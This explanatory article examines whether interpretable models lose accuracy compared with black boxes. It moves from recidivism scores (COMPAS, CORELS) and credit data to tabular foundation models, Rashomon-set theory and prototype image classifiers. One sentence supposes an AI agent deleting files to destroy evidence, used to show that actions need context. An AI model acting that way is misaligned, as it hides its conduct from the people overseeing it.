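# Does the finding that interpretable models cost no accuracy extend from criminal risk prediction to advanced AI?

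## What did the comparison of interpretable and black-box risk models show?

Interpretable machine learning builds models whose workings a person can follow. Designers restrict a model's form, for instance to a few if-then rules or a sum of points, so that a reader can trace how the facts of a case lead to the prediction. A black box is a model that outsiders cannot follow. In criminal justice, rules short enough to memorise have predicted new arrests about as well as a commercial product with more than a hundred inputs. This is the best-known evidence against the assumption, held by many researchers, that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concluded from this and similar cases that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. Nearly all of her evidence came from tables of data. Whether her conclusion also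 holds for systems that handle images, language and actions depends first on what those comparisons measured.

### Scoring defendants

A recidivism risk score estimates how likely a person is to offend again or, more exactly, to be arrested again within a set period, often two years. American courts and parole boards consult these scores when they decide on bail, sentences and release. Equivant's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the most widely discussed product. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask a defendant 137 questions after arrest, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk and 8 to 10 as high. Authorities had applied COMPAS to more than a million offenders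 by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*.

Equivant does not publish the formula for COMPAS. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) points out that "black box" has two senses. A function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as a deep neural network usually is, or a company may keep it secret. COMPAS is secret but probably not very complicated. Experts designed it by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read the model if Equivant released it. An analyst studying a complicated public model at least knows its input variables and can examine its parts, whereas outsiders may not even be able to run test cases on a secret one.

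Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that fits on an index card. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program by Rudin and several colleagues, produced the model from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida.

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
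3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 19-year-old man with a clean record falls under the first rule, and a 40-year-old with two prior offences falls through to the last line. The list looks like something a tired probation officer might have made up, but it is the exact solution of an optimisation problem. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

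$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

The constant λ is the extra error one would accept to drop a rule. At λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them without checking them. It solved the Broward problem in under a minute.

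Rudin reports that COMPAS and the CORELS list have similar true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative rates on the Broward data. The true positive rate is the share of people with a later arrest whom the model had flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of people without one whom it had flagged. Subtracting these rates from one gives the false negative and true negative rates, respectively. Similarity on these rates is more informative than equal overall accuracy, because two models can be right equally often while one flags far too many people and the other far too few.

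Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result with standard statistical methods. Their 2018 paper, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear predictor with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which uses 137. The two-variable model was right in 67% of cases and COMPAS in 65%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a seven-variable version reached 66.6%, against 65.4% for COMPAS, so the five extra variables brought no visible improvement. Untrained people were almost as accurate. Dressel and Farid had 400 online participants judge 50 short descriptions of defendants each, and *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives their average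 accuracy as 62%.

About 45% of the people in the Broward data reoffended within two years, so a rule that always predicts no reoffending would be right about 55% of the time. COMPAS and the simple models are all ten to twelve percentage points more accurate than that.

COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy, though. If Rudin is right that it is a readable checklist kept secret, its tie with CORELS shows only that secrecy and 130 extra questions added no accuracy in one Florida county. For evidence on how a short rule compares with a large machine-learned model, Rudin relies on two earlier, less famous comparisons, one by Zeng, Ustun and Rudin and the other by Tollenaar and van der Heijden. She takes them to show that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict recidivism about equally well, across many definitions of recidivism and many types of crime.

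### The wording of Rudin's claim

Rudin's claim is narrower than the view she is often cited for, that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. In the heading of the relevant passage, she calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability", which allows for a trade-off in some cases. Her central statement covers "structured data with meaningful features", which means tabular data in which each column, such as age or number of prior arrests, has a meaning of its own. For such data, Rudin writes, there is "often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers (deep neural networks, boosted decision trees, random forests) and much simpler ones (logistic regression, decision lists). This comparison applies "after preprocessing", so someone has to have worked on the columns first.

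In an appendix to the paper, Rudin identifies image and speech recognition as exceptions, where the choice of algorithm does affect performance. For computer vision she makes a weaker claim, that "some forms of interpretability can be imbued directly into the models without losing accuracy", and supports it with image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. She also allows that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, though she had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk.

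Rudin also argues that interpretability helps people improve a model as they build it. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a frozen copy of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, it found errors in the dataset and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved performance more than any change of algorithm. The most accurate predictors at the end were sparse. This is her account of one project without a control group, but if it generalises, benchmarks on fixed datasets understate what interpretable models can do.

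Rudin objects to keeping a black-box model and explaining it afterward, usually with a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's outputs. She argues that a short explanation of a complicated model cannot be entirely faithful to what the model computes, because a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a second model can reproduce the predictions from different variables. Rudin raises this objection to the linear model of COMPAS built by the news organisation ProPublica. The CORELS list avoids the problem because the rule a person matches, such as "male and aged 19", is the whole reason for the prediction.

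She then suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Much therefore depends on how much accuracy is lost by using the best interpretable model instead of the best black box, on the same task with the same data and budget. Her explanation for why this loss is so often near zero is that many different models fit such data almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

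### The same result on credit data

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran a public competition on explaining credit decisions. Entrants used about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 columns of credit bureau data, to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected entrants to build a black-box model and explain it afterwards. A team that included Rudin submitted a model that needed no separate explanation and won the FICO Recognition Award.

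Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the model in full. They first cut each column into steps. The column "external risk estimate", for example, has thresholds at 64, 71, 76 and 81, and an applicant with a value of 33 lies below all four and collects 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points. They then sort the 23 columns into ten groups with a common subject, such as delinquency or length of credit history. Each group *k* adds up its points and converts them into a small risk estimate of its own, and a second layer combines the ten estimates:

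$$r_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{p \in \text{group } k} f_p(x_p)\Big), \qquad r = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k r_k\Big).$$

Here $f_p$ is the step function for column *p*, the *b*'s and α's are fitted constants, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has the form of a small neural network with most of its connections missing. The designers also made the predicted risk move only in the sensible direction as certain columns increase, so a longer credit history, for example, can never raise an applicant's risk.

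The table shows results for several of the models Chen and colleagues tested, averaged over ten held-out portions of the data. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Accuracy, original columns | Accuracy, stepped columns | AUC, stepped columns |
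|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The additive model scored highest, but its lead over the best black boxes is well under the two-point spread between test portions, so the fair reading is that interpretability caused no measurable loss of accuracy. Cutting the data columns into steps raised logistic regression by more than three points and XGBoost by more than two, so preparing the data improved accuracy more than any choice among the leading models. Rudin's phrase "after preprocessing" refers to this kind of preparation. The team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), explains that a tie is to be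 expected because each of the 23 columns is itself interpretable, and most algorithms perform almost the same on such data.

The two-point gain in the table for boosted trees when the columns were cut beforehand is a little suspicious, because boosted trees choose their own thresholds and should not need this step. The black boxes might therefore have done better with more tuning. Rudin herself warns that authors tend to tune their own method harder than its rivals.

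### Tables in 2026

The interpretable models that now do best on tables are additive, like the FICO entry. An additive model gives each column a curve of its own and sums the heights:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

sometimes with extra terms for selected pairs of columns. A reader can plot every curve and check it. The leading version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which learns its curves by boosting, the technique of adding many small corrections one after another.

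*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of interpretable methods. It tested 16 methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) came first in both groups. For quantities the order was clear, with plain linear models near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the kind that matters in bail and lending, EBMs had a slight edge and the other methods overlapped almost entirely, except for naive Bayes, which performed poorly. A method that searches for the sparsest good decision tree took about a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-building and produced smaller trees of comparable accuracy. Because all 16 methods count as interpretable, the study doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, they lose relative to black-box models.

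*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares interpretable models with black boxes. On 24 real tables, the boosted-tree program LightGBM averaged an AUC of 0.9094, and the EBM, whose few dozen curves an analyst can inspect one by one, averaged 0.9080. The difference is about 0.14 points, where a point is 0.01. On 16 synthetic tables, the EBM was ahead, with 0.9350 against 0.9301 for the better of the two boosted-tree programs. The paper also proposes a much more compact model, which has 14 to 28 times fewer pieces and is short enough to keep in mind as a whole. Over all 40 tables, this model trailed XGBoost by 1.2 points and the EBM by 1.4, though only the gap with the EBM is statistically significant.

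The loss in accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. On a standard dataset for predicting income, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) lists an AUC of 0.907 for logistic regression, 0.927 for XGBoost and 0.928 for the EBM. These figures come from the documentation of the software package that contains the EBM, so they warrant some caution, but they fit the other results. Anyone who had tried only logistic regression would have reported that interpretability lowered AUC by 0.02, a loss that the EBM avoids.

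*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where high-order interactions dominate, that is, where the outcome depends on many columns jointly. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an odd number of five switches are on. No single switch or pair of switches carries any information about the alarm, so a sum of curves and pair terms can predict it no better than chance. EBMs come close to boosted trees on real tables with meaningful columns, which suggests that such interactions seldom dominate there.

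Tabular foundation models, which came after Rudin's paper, have opened a new performance gap. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on huge numbers of tables, mostly synthetic. Given the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, it returns predictions in one pass, without any fitting to that table. The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, and it is a black box because it is too complicated to follow. Its developers' report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), says that it beat boosted trees tuned for an hour, on a private benchmark of over 100 industrial uses. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from outside the company, also found an advantage, with an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification tables and a 95% interval for the difference of 1.0 to 4.7 points.

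Credit risk is the most useful area to examine closely because it is FICO's own field. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, averaged an AUC of 0.764, and CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees, averaged 0.750. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was larger when there were fewer past cases to learn from. With samples of 750 rows, TabPFN-3 reached 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. This means that out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, TabPFN-3 ranked 27 more correctly than logistic regression did. With 30,000 rows, its lead over CatBoost shrank to nine pairs in 1,000. On the harder task of predicting what share of a defaulted loan the lender will lose, with only 130 rows, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variation and linear regression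 17%.

Those losses in accuracy are real, but they probably overstate the loss from using an interpretable model. Baesens and colleagues did not include an EBM or any other modern additive model. Their interpretable models were logistic and linear regression, and Billa and colleagues found that plain linear models ranked near the bottom for predicting quantities. If EBMs perform about as well as boosted trees on credit data, as they do elsewhere, the loss on an average table of defaults would be between one and two points of AUC, and more where there are few records. None of these studies measured that loss directly. The comparison also does not hold to "the same data", because a foundation model draws on regularities from its earlier training that a model fitted to one table never gets, though a lender choosing between the two will not care much about this difference.

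Logistic regression, the simple model, estimated the overall default rate more accurately than TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3's estimate was too low on all 14 tables, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was off by less than a tenth of a point. A bank that only ranks applicants can ignore this error, but one that sets aside capital against expected losses would have to correct for it.

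Some of the gap may close as black-box models become easier to interpret. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of tabular foundation models so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of known cases, with weights that people can inspect. They report performance on par with existing foundation models on 55 tables. But the weights are still computed by a network that nobody can interpret. A loan officer could see which past borrowers a prediction was based on, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

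## Why did simplicity cost nothing there, and which of the reasons hold elsewhere?

Requiring a model to be interpretable rules out other models. A lender that accepts only sums of readable curves, for example, can't use a boosted forest or a neural network, however accurate. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) builds a small theory on this observation. The theory explains how short rules and black boxes could be equally accurate on records of defendants and borrowers, and it doesn't need an agreed definition of "interpretable".

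### Interpretability as a constraint

Let $H$ be the set of all models that a learning method could return, and let $H_I$ be the subset that some judge, such as a parole board or a radiologist, accepts as interpretable. The standard may differ from task to task, as long as the judge does not set it by looking at the training data. For example, the judge might accept only shallow decision trees, or only neural networks without a hidden layer, which are linear models. Dziugaite and colleagues also allow for a panel of people who look at the regions of a picture that most influence a network, and who accept the network if those regions seem sensible. Nobody could write a formula for the set of networks the panel accepts, but the argument only requires that it be a subset of $H$.

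If $\hat h$ is the model that the method learns and $R$ is the error on new cases, then

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and more data cannot lower it. The estimation error arises because the method picks the model that best fits a sample, and that fit is partly due to chance.

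Restricting $H$ to $H_I$ cannot lower the approximation error, because the best model in a subset is at most as good as the best model in the whole set. But it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit the noise in a sample. An interpretability requirement can therefore reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it, depending on which change is larger. Suppose the best possible rule list has an error of 33% and the best possible network an error of 31%. With 1,000 records, training might produce a list with an error one point above the best list's and a network with an error four points above the best network's, so the list would have the lower error, at 34% compared with 35%. With a million records, both would come very close to the best possible error for their class, and the network's error would be about two points lower.

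Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard result that the estimation error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training records and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. With a hundred times as many records, the bound falls to a tenth. A small class's advantage in estimation error therefore shrinks as records accumulate, while any increase in approximation error remains. Rearrest studies tend to have thousands of records rather than billions, which favours short rules.

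The bound assumes that the model has learned from those $m$ records alone, but a pretrained model has also learned from other data. In the credit study by Baesens and colleagues, the foundation model TabPFN-3 had a larger lead over boosted trees on small samples than on large ones. Without pretraining, a model that flexible should overfit a small table badly. Frontier systems have had far more pretraining than TabPFN-3, so a simple model's protection against overfitting is probably a smaller advantage over them.

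*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) adds another set, made up of every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Requiring interpretability lowers accuracy by more than that margin only if this set and $H_I$ share no model. Fazelpour concludes that it would be a mistake to assume a loss in advance. Assuming no loss would be equally mistaken, because the overlap depends on the data and on how strict the judge is.

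Three things seem to explain why interpretable models can match the accuracy of complex ones on tabular data: the outcomes are hard to predict, many models perform almost equally well, and people had already made the columns meaningful.

### Unpredictable outcomes

Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on things missing from the data, such as whether the person finds a job. Statisticians use the term "noise" for this unpredictable part of the outcome and for errors in the records.

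Noise makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose chance flips each recorded outcome with probability $r$, independently of everything else. A model with true error $e$ then looks wrong in two situations: when it is right and chance has flipped the record, and when it is wrong and chance has left the record alone. Its observed error is

$$r(1-e) + (1-r)e = r + (1-2r)e.$$

If two models have true errors of 2% and 8% and $r$ is 0.3, their observed errors are 30.8% and 33.2%, so the six-point gap shrinks to 2.4 points. On a test set of 1,000 people, chance typically moves a measured error rate of about 31% by 1.5 points in either direction, so a single test could easily miss the difference.

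The meaning of such a near-tie depends on the source of the noise. If the outcomes themselves are random, the 2.4 points are the whole practical difference, because nobody could have predicted the flipped cases. If the flips are mistakes in the records, the better model is really six points better, and most of its lead does not show up in the data. Rearrest data contain both kinds of noise, because some people's futures are undetermined and some people commit offences for which the police never arrest them. A finding that interpretable models lose no accuracy on arrest records is therefore weaker evidence about predicting crimes than about predicting arrests.

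*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise also leads analysts to simple models and makes good ones easier to find. The argument starts from the variance of a model's errors, which is $p(1-p)$ for a model with error rate $p$. In the example above, the better model's variance rises from about 0.02 to 0.21, roughly elevenfold. A higher variance widens the expected gap between performance on the training data and performance on new cases, and the paper proves a bound in which one term grows with the square root of the variance. An analyst who checks models on held-out data sees the wider gap and, if sensible, switches to a simpler class. In that class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best one, so an even simpler good model may turn up.

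They tested parts of this path on real tabular data. On four datasets, they flipped more and more labels and chose the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, which checks models on held-out portions of the data. The chosen depth fell as the noise rose. On 14 datasets, the share of good trees fell as the depth allowed rose from 1 to 7, and on six datasets, the share of good linear models fell as the number of columns used rose from one to four. In another experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed every good tree of limited depth. The number of good trees rose with the noise on average, and the COMPAS and FICO data had more of them than cleaner datasets did.

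Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the link between noise and the number of good models comes more from experiments than from tight theorems. The argument also depends on the analyst noticing overfitting and switching to a simpler class of models. It is still convincing for tabular data about people, because the outcomes are noisy and the samples are modest, and both favour simple models.

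Most picture labels are different because they describe something already in the picture, and people mostly agree that a picture of a dog shows a dog. Some pictures are labeled wrongly, but a second look can usually correct the label. If $r$ is 0.01, the formula leaves 5.9 of the six points visible. Many agent tasks are equally clear-cut, since a repaired program either passes its tests or fails them.

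Low noise also reduces the benefit of constraining a model. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when the best models in a class make almost no errors, estimation error can shrink in proportion to $d/m$ instead of $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $d/m$ is one hundredth, that is 1% instead of 10%, ignoring constants. A flexible model may therefore overfit very little on a clean task, while an interpretable model that cannot reach near-zero error does not get this faster rate to offset its higher approximation error.

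Noise alone does not make simple models as accurate as complex ones. Language models train by predicting the next word, which is an extremely noisy task because dozens of words could follow "she opened the". Large networks still do it far better than simple word-counting models. Noise shrinks the gap between a good and a bad model without closing it, and a very long training text makes even a small gap easy to detect. Noise therefore favours simplicity most when records are also scarce.

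The noise therefore depends on the question, whatever kind of system answers it. If a court gave a frontier system a defendant's case file and asked whether police would arrest that person again within two years, the outcome would be about as hard to predict as it was for COMPAS. A short rule might well be as accurate as the frontier system, unless the file held strong evidence that the dataset's columns left out.

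### An abundance of nearly equal models

Rudin's own explanation for the tie concerns the number of good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named the phenomenon after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a dataset, a class of models $F$ and a margin $\theta$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training error $\hat L$ lies within the margin of the lowest:

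$$\{ f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \},$$

where $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest training error. At $\theta = 0.01$, these are all the models within one percentage point of the best. Rudin's argument then runs as follows.

1. The data are finite, so they cannot settle which of many models is best, and the Rashomon set is large.
2. A large set of models with diverse predictions probably includes some that a simple function can approximate well.
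3. A simple function that stays close to a good model is itself nearly as accurate, so it belongs to the set too.
4. An accurate and interpretable model therefore exists, and the remaining task is to find it.

Rudin writes that a larger Rashomon set "probably contains interpretable models", that she suspects large sets are common, and that interpretable models should turn up across domains "if this theory holds". This is a conjecture about the datasets people meet in practice. It could not be a theorem about all data, because many neural networks can accurately predict an alarm that sounds when an odd number of switches are on, but no additive model can.

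*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives two conditions under which the conclusion does follow. First, the loss must be smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's outputs changes its measured error only slightly. Otherwise, a simple model could be very close to a good one and still perform badly. Second, the simple models must be spread through the complex class so that every good complex model has a simple one nearby. Otherwise, the simple models could all be clustered far from every good model. When both conditions hold, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping regions of a certain size that fit inside it.

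The guarantee of a good simple model depends mostly on the requirement that every good model have a simple neighbour, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The same paper also gives a version in which the simple models are chosen at random. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, and someone labels 526 of them all "simple" at random, there is a good simple model with a probability of at least 99%. If only 0.1% are good, 5,156 models need the label for the same probability. But nobody chooses a class of simple models at random. According to the paper, the example is artificial, and an analyst cannot check the main assumption because it concerns errors on unseen cases.

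Rudin's group proposed an indirect test. If many different kinds of algorithm perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is likely to be large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model in it. Rearrest and credit data clearly pass this test. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that neural networks have an advantage over other approaches on images, sound and text, so there is much less reason to expect that an equally accurate simple model exists for such raw data.

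Good neural networks are nevertheless plentiful. An engineer who retrains a network from a different random start usually gets different weights and about the same accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification, and Fazelpour treats it as much the same phenomenon as a Rashomon set. Some of these networks differ only in how their hidden units are numbered. Renumbering the units changes the weights but not the outputs, so a layer of ten units has more than three million equivalent versions. Other networks do differ in substance, but if they all take millions of multiplications to run, having a million of them does not make a short model more likely. The 2019 conditions require a simple model close to the good ones, and having many good networks does not provide one.

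Low error narrows the choice further. The 2023 paper on noise defines the diversity of a Rashomon set as the average share of cases on which two of its distinct sets of predictions disagree. If the best model has error $L$, this share is at most

$$2(L+\theta)(1-(L+\theta)) + 2\theta.$$

With a margin of one point, the bound is 47% for an error of 33%, which is about the error of the two-variable rearrest model, and 8% for an error of 2%. A simple model of rearrest could thus disagree with a black box about a large share of defendants and still be equally accurate, because each would be right about different people. On a clean image task, two accurate models are both right about nearly every picture, so a simple model that matched the network's accuracy would have to give the same answer on almost all of them.

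A simple model also has to be findable. Rudin allows that interpretable models "may be hard to find through optimization", and Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the difficulty is provable. Formulas with three parts joined by "or", such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", are easy to read. But no efficient method can reliably learn them from data and return them in this form, unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. The task becomes feasible if the method may return a longer equivalent that few people would want to read, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F". With 20 yes-or-no columns, the method has to consider up to 64,000 such conditions.

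Better search helps simple models on tabular data, and some of their supposed loss of accuracy came from poor search. Rudin and colleagues compare two decision trees on a standard test problem. The classic CART method from 1984 built a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69.4% of test cases, while a modern optimal method found one with nine leaves that was right on 73.2%. When they wrote, optimal methods could handle thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no columns within about ten minutes, and the time often grew exponentially with the number of columns. Images are much larger inputs than that, since a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers.

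### Who did the work of representation

Many models can be written as two steps,

$$f(x) = h(g(x)),$$

where $g$ turns the raw input $x$ into features and $h$ turns the features into a prediction. For the rule lists and additive models of the tabular studies, people had carried out most of $g$ before any learning began. Police officers and clerks had turned events on a street into an entry called "prior arrest". Analysts had then cut ages and debts into useful ranges. The algorithm had to learn only $h$, and a short $h$ was enough.

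One of the risk scores in Rudin's paper shows how much the columns contribute. It has five lines, one of which adds a point for two or more prior arrests. For a 30-year-old to whom no other line applies, having two prior arrests raises the score from zero to one and the estimated risk of arrest within three years from 26.9% to 50.0%. A defendant's lawyer can check the arrest record and find that one entry belongs to somebody else, or argue that an arrest without a conviction should not count.

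Suppose that an image classifier adds a point whenever the pixel in row 90, column 140 is brighter than a certain value. This rule is just as short and exact, and any reader can apply it, but nobody can judge whether it is sensible, because the pixel shows sky in one photograph and a feather in the next. A small movement of the camera also changes the pixel's value, even though the scene is the same. Rudin herself says that sparsity in pixel space "does not make sense".

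A single word or action carries more meaning than a single pixel, but that meaning still depends on context. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but in "not only" it doesn't. When an agent working on a computer deletes a file, it may be doing routine tidying or destroying evidence, depending on its earlier actions. A data column for "number of files deleted" would be clearly named but would miss this difference.

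Simplicity therefore does not make a model of raw inputs interpretable. A sum of points for single pixels loses accuracy, because the information lies in combinations of many pixels. Even if the sum were accurate, its terms would mean nothing to a person. Researchers could use simplicity as a stand-in for interpretability on tabular data, where shorter models are usually easier to understand, but for raw data they have to decide which part of the calculation a person should be able to follow.

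Even with tabular data, a reader of an interpretable model can see only how it uses the columns. The "external risk estimate" in the credit data is itself a score, and a borrower who reads the winning FICO model learns how many points the estimate contributes but not how it was calculated. An institution produced that estimate and can be asked about it, whereas no clerk or analyst can explain what a feature stands for when a network learns $g$.

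### Three kinds of transparency

Claims about interpretable models of images, language and agents concern at least three different properties.

- Every step is readable. A person can follow the calculation from the input to the output, as with the CORELS list or an additive model, and each quantity along the way has a meaning.
- Only the last step is readable. A network learns the features, and a person can follow how the model combines them. Networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, or that predict through named concepts, belong here.
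- The internal mechanism is traceable. Researchers can follow the calculation inside $g$ from unit to unit, at least for one behaviour, even if it is long and the units have no everyday names.

These properties exclude very different numbers of models, so they probably reduce accuracy by different amounts. Requiring every step to be readable rules out nearly all of the networks that are most accurate on raw data. Requiring a simple last step may rule out no models, because an ordinary image classifier already ends with a weighted sum of features, and anyone could print the weights. This requirement excludes models only if the features must also correspond to something a person recognises, and the loss of accuracy then depends on how strict that condition is. Requiring traceable mechanisms restricts $g$ itself, for example by limiting the number of connections in the network, so finding that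 a readable last step reduces accuracy only slightly would not be evidence that the same is true of traceable mechanisms.

Rudin and colleagues argue that the tabular result extends to raw data, because work on vision benchmarks has already shown that we need not choose between accurate black boxes and less accurate interpretable models. According to their survey, researchers have built many networks, even for the hardest vision benchmarks, "that do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability". They add that requiring a model to be extremely sparse almost always reduces accuracy, but that sparsity is only one form of interpretability and the wrong one for natural images.

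If the benchmark results hold up, the reply refutes the broad claim that interpretability of any kind must reduce accuracy, but it does so only for a readable last step. The same survey separates feature extraction from prediction in computer vision, and it acknowledges that a person may not be able to understand the full mapping from the image to the features. The person can still look at a feature, such as a patch that the network matches with a stored picture of a sparrow's wing, and judge whether the match is plausible. Rudin and colleagues also state explicitly that interpretability is defined differently for raw data. The claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy therefore concerns a different property for the CORELS list than for a bird classifier, whose interpretability gives users much less.

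In their survey, Rudin and colleagues extend the argument to a robotic surgeon. They see no reason to believe that an interpretable surgeon would be worse than a black-box one, since interpretable models can solve the most difficult vision benchmarks. But those benchmarks differ greatly from surgery. A benchmark requires one label per picture, whereas a surgeon chooses a long series of movements, each of which changes the conditions for the next. If only the model's last step were readable, the hospital might learn that the robot cut because the tissue resembled a stored picture of a tumour, but not why the network matched the two, which an investigator would most need to know after a wrong cut.

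## Can image classifiers be interpretable without losing accuracy?

Much of the evidence that image classifiers can be interpretable with little loss of accuracy comes from photographs of birds. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) contains 11,788 pictures of 200 species, labelled with visual attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Two designs identified the species almost as accurately as ordinary networks. Prototype networks compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and concept bottlenecks predict the species through named attributes. Both designs are meant to make only the last step interpretable.

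### Comparing parts with stored examples

*This Looks Like That* (2018), by Chen, Li and colleagues including Rudin, introduced a prototype network named ProtoPNet. The model classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker as follows.

1. A convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image layer after layer, turns the picture into a grid of seven by seven cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes, roughly, that part of the picture.
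2. The model compares every cell with every prototype. A prototype is a list of the same length, copied from one cell of a training picture. Each species has ten, so there are 2,000 in all. If $d$ is the distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The value is large for a near match and close to zero for a poor one.
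3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. On the woodpecker, a stored woodpecker head scored 6.499 and a stored wing 4.392.
4. Each species receives a weighted sum of these similarities, and the species with the highest total wins.

This is a points system, much like a credit score, except that the points come from resembling a particular head or wing.

Training first adjusts the filters and the prototypes together. Besides the classification error, the loss has a term that pulls some cell of every picture towards a prototype of the picture's species, and another that pushes the picture's cells away from other species' prototypes. The procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same species, so that a user can look at the stored part. Finally, it refits the weights and drives those that link a species to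 other species' prototypes towards zero, so that a picture earns few points for one species by not looking like another.

Chen and colleagues built the model on six standard networks and trained the unmodified versions on the same pictures, cropped around the bird.

| Underlying network | Prototype version | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
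| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
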